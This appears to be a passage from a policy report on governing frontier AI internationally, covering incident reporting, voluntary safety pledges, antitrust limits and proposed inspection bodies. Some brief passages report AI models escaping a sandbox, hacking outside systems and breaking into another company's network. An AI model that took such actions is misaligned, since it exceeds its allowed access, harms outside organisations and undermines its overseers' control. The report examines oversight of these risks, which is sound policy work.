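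Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers doubt the Act reaches this far because it exempts research and testing. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and a model inside another company's network is operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate check of a system for its intended purpose. The code's commitment to track incidents over a model's "entire" life cycle supports the Commission's argument, though a voluntary code cannot extend the law.

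The exemption made more sense when a model in a laboratory could not affect anyone outside it. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. One anonymous employee is limited evidence, but OpenAI also disclosed, the day before it announced the July break-in, that a model in internal use had escaped its sandbox, a closed-off software environment. Anthropic had disclosed a case involving internal use in April.

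### Openly released weights

Most of the duties described so far assume that the developer still controls its model. Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Under the EU code, publication also ends the duty to protect the weights from theft.

Incident reporting is also harder for downloadable models, because a developer can look for signs of misuse on its own computers but cannot see what someone does with a downloaded copy. Signatories to the code are supposed to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and to give outsiders a way to report them. If a criminal uses a model quietly, the misuse may not show up through any of these channels.

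The gap matters more as open models improve. Chinese open-weight models trailed closed ones by only months in the British institute's hacking tests, so a government that restricts a closed model may gain less than a year before anyone can get similar abilities. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have signed neither the EU code nor the Paris Call.

Open weights also have advantages for the countries with the least influence. Their scientists can test the model, and a foreign government cannot switch it off. A general ban would remove both advantages. No international procedure exists for deciding, before publication, whether a particular model is too dangerous to release with open weights. The EU requires a risk assessment for the most powerful open models, but only if the developer offers them on the European market.

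### Emergencies and incident reports

The closest thing to an emergency service is a network of contact points, open day and night, under the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime. Just Security cautions that only parties to the convention can use it, and only for certain kinds of police cooperation. The network could help the Dutch police preserve evidence from the break-in, but it has no procedure for deciding whether banks elsewhere should disconnect a model.

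Chatham House finds that no international institution yet looks well suited to handling a global AI crisis. National supervisors have had to write their own advice. Canada's banking supervisor published a bulletin on frontier AI in April 2026 and updated it on 13 July, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. The bulletin ties its advice to the supervisor's existing guidelines on technology, resilience and outside suppliers. Canadian banks can use it to prepare, but they still have no assurance that the developer will warn them.

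The five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's could have been much more dangerous if the victim had been a defence ministry, which might have suspected a foreign intelligence service. Just Security proposes agreements between governments to notify each other of AI incidents, comparable to nuclear hotlines, with a minimum response that every signatory could manage under its existing laws. The agreements would need no new organisation and might take months instead of years. They would work only if developers told their own governments quickly, which American law mostly does not require.

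Governments also need a shared place to collect reports of less urgent cases. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California and New York have since passed their laws, so more authorities now hold reports, but they don't pool them. The OECD's database relies on news stories, and the signatories of the Paris Call have only agreed to explore whether a sharing mechanism would help.

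California's first public report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Because the law covers so few companies, officials may have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid identifying developers.

Near misses are even less likely to reach another government. The EU code defines them, but a developer has to include them only when it reports a serious incident and finds a connected pattern. If an engineer stopped a test model just before it reached an outside network, only the company might have a record of it.

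Finance offers a model for standardizing incident reports. In April 2025 the FSB published a common format for reporting operational incidents, so that a bank working in several countries could give each authority much the same information. A similar format for frontier AI would make existing reports easier to compare and pass on, though it would not oblige anyone to report.

### Verification

Companies and governments make many promises about frontier AI that outsiders cannot check. According to Just Security, there is no credible way to verify claims about what a model can do, how a developer trained it or how safe it is. Chatham House says regulators mostly depend on developers' own reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily.

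The AI Office comes closest to closing this gap for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave it documents about the summer's incidents, but according to Constantin, the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. That shows why compulsory powers are useful. But the replies are still the companies' own accounts, and the office has few staff to check them.

Almost no international arrangements exist for verifying AI agreements between governments. If the United States and China agreed not to train a certain kind of model, no existing body would have the right to inspect either country's data centres. The Paris Call does not oblige signatories to admit inspectors. Whether inspections could work without exposing trade or military secrets is a separate and partly technical question.

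### Countries without a seat or the means to test

Bangladesh has more than 170 million people, but it is not a member of the G7, the G20 or the FSB, and it has no institute in the testing network. It can speak in the UN's Global Dialogue, but governments have not negotiated any commitments there. Yet it is as exposed to cybercrime as richer countries. In 2016 hackers stole $81 million from its central bank's account in New York.

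Many governments support texts that others wrote. According to Faveri and colleagues, 49 governments outside the G7 had joined the Hiroshima Process Friends Group by October 2025, but developing countries had little part in writing the rules on AI. The rules can therefore be impractical. For example, a safety standard may assume that a country has an accredited laboratory, or that a hospital can replace old software within days.

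According to Chatham House, many developing countries prioritize access to technology over strict rules because they depend on the United States or China for it. This leaves them with little leverage if they later want a developer to change a model.

Travel funding would get more officials into the meetings. Testing is harder to share, because a laboratory in Dhaka would need skilled staff, computing power and access to the model. Donors could pay for the staff and computing power, but access to a closed model would still depend on the developer, or on a government with the power to make the developer grant it.

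## How do voluntary commitments become binding?

Most of frontier developers' safety promises are voluntary. Researchers who checked the early ones found that companies had kept some, had published no evidence on others, and had worded many so loosely that nobody could tell whether they had been kept. A pledge becomes a duty once somebody can punish a company for breaking it. Legislation is the most direct way to make pledges binding, but governments and companies have also tried a treaty, conditions on market access and an industry body.

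### What the companies promised

Seven companies made the first big set of pledges at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what the models can do. In its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the Biden White House promised to pursue bipartisan legislation, but Congress never passed any.

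Companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
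|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15, then Apple | 16 at first, later 20 | 6 |
| Main promises | Testing, security, public reporting | A published safety framework with risk thresholds | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Penalty | None | None | None announced |

### How well they kept their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

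The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

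The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them had published nothing that earned a point. Wang and colleagues give two different averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores they report.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Except on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence, and they may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. High scores can also mislead, as when a company that made no image or audio models got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound. Nor can the scores show whether the pledges changed anything, because nobody had measured what the companies were doing before they signed.

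The Seoul commitments are easier to study because they produced documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

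Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used noncommittal phrases like "may consider", even about pausing development. If a company promises to stop when a risk becomes "severe" but doesn't explain how it will measure severity, it can always claim that the risk isn't severe yet. Several companies judged their risks relative to what competitors were doing, which could let standards fall across the industry. Some had also weakened their promises in later versions without a clear justification.

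The benchmark is demanding, and one of its designers, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study. A young industry could reasonably score lower than airlines do. But the complaint about vague wording is valid whichever benchmark is used.

Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic a score of 80%, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%. The results are compatible because Wang's team gave credit for minimal evidence of loosely worded actions, while Stelling's team assessed whether a company's promises were precise and complete. Neither team could check what happened inside the companies.

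### The 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, were not among them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing". The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

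Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed on dates with the companies in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held an independent board committee meeting to review its compliance.

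These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 pledges, since a company either will or won't have hired an auditor by New Year. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse describes the dates as binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but also reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which seems more accurate.

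In the same week, several developers signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten promises about human-centred AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles in Scotland. The principles' legal status is unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed three sets of voluntary promises since September, counting the Paris Call, so companies are evidently willing to sign them.

Ordinary law can sometimes make such promises enforceable. The US Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that misleads consumers by advertising safety checks it doesn't carry out. But Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the commission.

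### Writing the pledge into law

California's 2025 law made the Seoul commitments a legal duty for large developers, whether or not they had signed them. Legislators did not have to decide how much risk is acceptable or which tests to use, because each developer writes its own rules and the state enforces them. Most of the leading companies had already agreed to do this, so they could hardly argue that it was impossible.

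The weakness of this method is that it turns vague pledges into vague duties. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. If a company has written that it "may consider" a pause, a prosecutor cannot show that it broke the law by carrying on. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to make its framework less precise, because precise promises are easier to break.

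The law limits this problem by listing the subjects a framework must cover and by requiring a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. That should at least stop companies from weakening their promises without explanation, though it doesn't stop them from doing so openly.

A federal law could cover the whole country, but Trump opposes one. Democrats will lead the next Congress, and Bill Gates has already sent it an open letter asking for a separate AI regulator. To enact a law, Democrats would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

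### Signing a treaty

Governments can also bind one another by treaty. The main example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The United States, Canada and Japan also helped negotiate the convention, and all three have signed it, as have Britain and the EU.

Countries that join the convention must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess and reduce risks, keep records that let people challenge decisions made with AI, and offer remedies to people whose rights it has violated. They must also consider whether to suspend or ban some uses. Each country reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. No court can punish a country that falls short, and the parties are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation.

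The convention binds private companies less strictly than public authorities. It applies in full to governments and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each country chooses between applying the convention's obligations directly and taking "other appropriate measures" that fit its purpose. This compromise made signing easier for governments that disliked binding rules for business, but the convention may therefore add little to what a frontier developer must already do under domestic law.

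The convention does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The convention might therefore cover a laboratory test in which a model broke into a hospital's network, but probably not a test that stayed inside the laboratory.

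The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. In late 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature, it still had too few ratifications. Signing alone creates very few obligations, and a government can sign a treaty that its successor never ratifies. The Biden administration signed this one for the United States.

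### Making market access conditional

A government can bar a company from selling in its market, or refuse to buy from the company, until it keeps its commitments. This threat is much stronger than most fines. A developer that earned $50 billion a year from American customers would lose about $137 million each day it was shut out, while the maximum fine for a violation in California is $1 million. But a small country that provides 1% of a company's revenue has far less leverage.

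Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a scheme of this kind on 14 July 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit new models up to 30 days before release to an American standards body, which would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required to release a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

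Starting with a voluntary phase lets testers find out how long a review takes before delays become expensive, and lets companies object to bad tests before anyone has to pass them. But unless a law sets a date or a clear condition for ending that phase, a company that likes it can argue every year that the process is still unproven.

In June, OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A critique from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the plan includes a "procurement gate", presumably a rule that agencies may buy only from developers that meet the plan's requirements. The institute argues that the most important requirements depend on steps the plan doesn't mention. For instance, an agency cannot insist on audited models before there are qualified auditors and an agreed standard for them to use.

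### An industry body that polices its members

Hassabis based his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for these firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Under US law, almost every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of that business. A public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

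Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body on this model, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in The Information that they hope to launch it by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies have not explained what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

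The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies went ahead without it. The new body would therefore lack the two things that make FINRA effective, which are a public supervisor and compulsory membership. Developers could leave if they disagreed with it, without losing most of their business as a brokerage firm does when FINRA expels it.

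There is still a reasonable case for the plan. Congress has not acted, and three companies can set up a body much faster than a government can pass a law. Much of the expertise for testing frontier models is in the private sector. Shared rules would also protect a careful developer from losing customers to a member that skipped the tests. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council in September that he wanted national and international standards, so the companies are not presenting self-regulation as a substitute for public rules. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the September accord as a step towards self-regulation, though he sees unanswered questions.

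Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. The main worry is that companies fund their own evaluators, which the Council on Foreign Relations compares to banks paying credit-rating agencies to grade their products before the 2008 crisis. FINRA tries to avoid this conflict of interest by giving public representatives a majority on its board. The council would go further by using only non-industry money to write safety standards, while companies would pay for shared testing tools.

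The council also doubts that the EU, the UK, South Korea or Japan would accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. These governments would be more likely to accept it if they had seats on its board or could repeat its tests, but the published plans include neither.

### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Competitors that agree to limit competition can break American antitrust law, which lets injured customers claim three times their losses. A developer is allowed to delay a model on its own, but if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay theirs by three months, a court might find the agreement illegal even if both companies feared an accident.

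The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves because they thought low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that only Congress could decide that competition was too risky. Encouragement from the White House is also a weak defence. In 1940 the Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known of it and approved.

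Agreeing on how to test a model is much safer, because courts normally weigh the benefits of a technical standard against any harm to competition. Standards bodies can still be held liable. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society after people connected with one manufacturer had used its safety code to discredit a rival's boiler part. A committee of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic staff that failed a smaller competitor's model could expect a similar lawsuit. A 2004 law limits the damages a standards organisation may have to pay, but the limit does not cover participating companies.

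FINRA largely avoids the antitrust problem because the SEC supervises it, and courts have held that securities regulation overrides antitrust law where the two conflict. The new authority lost the prospect of similar protection when it lost its federal backing. Enforcement is especially awkward without that protection. Matching the effect of expulsion from FINRA might require members to persuade cloud companies or chipmakers not to serve a developer that broke the rules, which would look like an illegal boycott.

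On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development is an unlawful agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something, since executives may say similar things in public without a deal. They may also struggle to show harm, because the companies kept launching products, including a large set that OpenAI presented 11 days after the lawsuit. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, though, if lawyers tell safety teams to stop comparing plans with other companies.

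Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies that they may share test results and incident reports. Guidance probably could not protect companies from lawsuits over a joint pause, because private plaintiffs can sue even when regulators approve. To provide that protection, Congress would have to pass an exemption, or a public authority would have to order the pause.

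### Britain's Manchester Compact

The British government wants to start with an agreement among states. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" between the United States, China and the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

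The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles:

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

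Burnham told the committee that the independent experts might work inside the companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). That would be a considerable change from today's voluntary access. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami.

The compact is a proposal that UK Prime Minister Burnham is asking other governments to support (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026), and it has no legal force. Even if the G20 adopted it at the November 2027 summit, developers would have new duties only where national law created them.

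Britain has no such law and no timetable for one. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation with stronger independent oversight. The government replied on 20 November that existing regulators would continue to have a role. Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

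There are sensible reasons for this order. Developers could comply with one set of rules more easily than with a British version that might soon have to change. Britain is also a fairly small market, so a strict law might lead developers to release their models elsewhere first.

The most serious objection is the delay. If the G20 agreed in November 2027 and Parliament then took a year to pass a law, British developers and their foreign competitors would face no new duties until about the end of 2028. If the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete kept growing at the rate the UN's scientific panel reported, it would be roughly 11 to 64 times greater after two years. The AI Security Institute warned Burnham that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham has acknowledged that governments may have to start on safeguards before the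 summit.

Waiting also gives other countries a say over British law. The G20 works by consensus, so one reluctant member could weaken or block the compact. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico analysis, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements within the British government. Burnham would also be asking other countries to accept independent checks that Britain does not require at home. He could avoid some of these problems with a short act giving the AI Security Institute the right to test models, and leave the rest for the negotiations.

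Politico compares the plan to the work of Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who brought governments together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Brown's task was easier in one respect, because G20 members already had banking supervisors to carry out what their leaders agreed.

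## What would a new international safety authority do?

In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the President of the European Commission asked UN members to consider creating an international institution for frontier AI. Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the appeal, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Stanciuc reported that the appeal had signatories from 20 countries when it came out on 21 September and from 21 when the Dutch government published it the next day.

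The statement makes three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, test their models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and evaluations they can trust. UN members should build on existing arrangements and "explore creating an international institution" with three tasks:

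- set standards
- verify that countries and companies comply
- convene states when a model's capabilities cross agreed thresholds

Stanciuc describes the second task as verifying compliance, but the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland has only "enable verification", which may be a smaller task. An institution would need its own inspectors to verify compliance, but it might enable verification just by writing the methods and training national inspectors, which governments would accept much more easily.

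Convening states is the most unusual task, because no international body now has a duty to call governments together when a developer builds a model with a dangerous new ability. The institution would need to receive test results in time to do this, but the statement doesn't specify who would send them or what the governments should do once they meet.

The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The signatory countries therefore have many users of frontier models but very few of their developers. Britain and France have since promoted their own agreements.

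### Guterres's framework and the call for red lines

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar request on 23 November 2026 at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, asking governments to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the framework's parts: shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency requirements; independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models; and help for countries that cannot implement these measures alone.

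Guterres wants the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would be around the time of the G20 summit where Britain hopes to agree its Manchester Compact. He also asked for more openness about near misses. His successor will have to lead the effort.

A day later he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of other technologies people trust. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes his examples as "aviation, medicine, nuclear energy and beyond". These industries have different international arrangements, so Guterres's remarks leave unclear which kind of oversight he had in mind. National agencies decide which medicines to approve, a UN agency audits countries' aviation authorities, and international inspectors check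 that nuclear material is not used in weapons.

Two other leaders at Bridgetown preferred to set conditions on the sale of AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a government buying AI should be able to cut off the model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". French president Emmanuel Macron said that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call before they could enter a market. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had already signed it. Neither idea needs a new authority, but Barbados would have little bargaining power unless larger countries insisted on the same terms.

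The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented at the UN in September 2025, had a stricter aim. Its more than 200 prominent supporters, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. A red line is a prohibition, whereas crossing a capability threshold usually brings extra duties. For example, governments might ban letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, however good the safeguards. With less than four weeks left, governments have made no such agreement, and Guterres's timetable would miss the deadline by 11 months.

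### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than anyone else in founding an organisation. The agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

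The first 29 signatories of the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed at the end of July, among them Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. China was the first country to ratify the agreement. On 9 November, days after the legislature's ratification, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and said the organisation still had to be put into operation (Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)).

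WAICO does not look like a safety authority so far. The ministry said WAICO's work would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. At the launch, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, but neither he nor the ministry is reported to have mentioned inspecting models or restricting developers. Many governments asked for training and computing power before the UN's Global Dialogue, so WAICO may well attract members with little interest in capability thresholds.

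China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN system. Guterres evidently didn't see it as a threat. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative. Countries also don't have to choose between WAICO and the Finnish and Norwegian statement. Kazakhstan's president praised WAICO in July and signed the statement in September.

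### What kinds of institution researchers have proposed

Most of the detailed designs date from 2023, soon after ChatGPT brought AI to the attention of heads of government. That year, Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, a governance organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project to do safety research.

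*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts the existing proposals by function into seven groups: scientific consensus, political consensus, coordination of national policies, enforcement of standards or restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and sharing of benefits. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue now do the first two, and WAICO is mostly meant for the last. A safety authority would have to do some of the other four, and its supporters disagree about which existing organisation it should resemble.

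### An inspectorate like the nuclear agency

In May 2023 three OpenAI leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An international authority would oversee projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect their systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict the systems' release.

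The IAEA begins with a country's own declaration of how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit the sites, measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. They compare the results with the declaration and ask the government to explain any difference. If they are not satisfied, the agency's board of 35 countries can find the government in breach of its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that December.

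For AI, governments might declare large data centres and every training run above an agreed size. Inspectors would check the declarations, test the finished model and examine how well the developer protected its weights. This is the only one of the designs that would let outsiders routinely inspect a company still allowed to work at the frontier.

Nuclear inspections have an exception that would badly weaken an AI inspectorate. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear material to inspection, but the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open. An AI inspectorate with the same rule would inspect countries such as Norway and Kenya thoroughly but let the United States and China exclude their laboratories.

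### Certifying countries, as in aviation

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a different approach in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their International AI Organization would certify countries and leave it to each country to regulate its own companies. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for national oversight of AI.
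2. The organisation examines whether a country's laws and regulator meet them.
3. If they do, the country receives a certificate, and the organisation repeats the examination from time to time.
4. Members ban imports of goods that contain or depend on AI from uncertified countries.
5. They can also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

The International Civil Aviation Organization does the first two steps for air safety. It audits national aviation authorities but cannot ground an airline. Individual countries put pressure on those that fall short. In 2021 the US aviation regulator decided that Mexico's oversight did not meet international standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico changed its law and strengthened its aviation agency, and the US regulator lifted the restriction in September 2023. The IAEA's inspectors had no comparable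 way to put pressure on Iran.

Certifying countries would also protect secrets well, because the organisation would examine regulators and rarely need to see a model. But the certificate's value would depend on the regulator, and a country could pass with an excellent law and a regulator with too few staff to enforce it. Without a federal statute, the United States would probably fail the first examination, so the other members would have to choose between banning American products and lowering the standard.

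The import ban would be harder to apply than a ban on flights. Airport staff know which country an aircraft comes from, but a German company that buys brake software may not know which model its supplier used to write it. The ban might work best for access to the models themselves and for chips, which come from only a few manufacturers. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a model trained for an army would need no certificate.

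### A board of national regulators

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested a "Geotechnology Stability Board" in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). They took the idea from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which has no legal powers and relies on its members to act in their own countries.

A board of this kind would bring together officials who already have the power to act on frontier models. The head of the EU's AI Office might sit beside officials from the US Commerce Department and the Cyberspace Administration of China. They could compare test results, agree on what developers should report, warn other governments, and review how well each member kept its promises. A board does not need a treaty, so finance ministers and heads of government could create one at a single summit, as the G20 did with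 the FSB.

The board would be well suited to convening states when a model crosses a threshold, because its members would already know one another and have secure ways to talk. It would be much less useful if its members disagreed, because under the FSB's consensus rule China or the United States could block any recommendation. A country with no AI regulator could send an official who had no power to act on anything the board agreed.

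### A joint laboratory like CERN

European governments founded CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to build machines that none of them could afford alone. People who want a "CERN for AI" mean at least two things.

The more modest version is the joint safety project that Ho and colleagues describe. Researchers from many countries would study how to control advanced models, with far more computing power than a university can offer. They would need access to AI companies' best models, which the companies might refuse for security reasons. Ho and colleagues also worry that the project could draw safety researchers away from frontier developers, where they may be more useful.

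In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose the ambitious version of such an authority, a multinational laboratory to develop the most advanced AI. Governments would forbid anyone else to do so. With no rivals to race against, the laboratory could stop whenever a test went badly. But it would have a monopoly on what might be the most powerful technology in the world, and its members would still need inspectors to make sure nobody else was building the same thing.

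The costs also differ greatly. CERN spends somewhat over a billion Swiss francs a year, and a budget of that size would pay for a great deal of safety research. But unless the ban on other developers came first, a laboratory meant to stay ahead of private developers would have to compete with cloud companies whose planned investment for 2026 is several hundred times CERN's budget.

### A treaty that halts the most advanced training

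The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, believes that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have a coalition led by the United States and China stop progress at the frontier until scientists knew how to continue safely. People could keep using existing models.

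The draft forbids training with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. Developers could train models with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations if they declared the work beforehand and accepted monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about two large servers) would have to keep it in a registered facility where inspectors could check its use.

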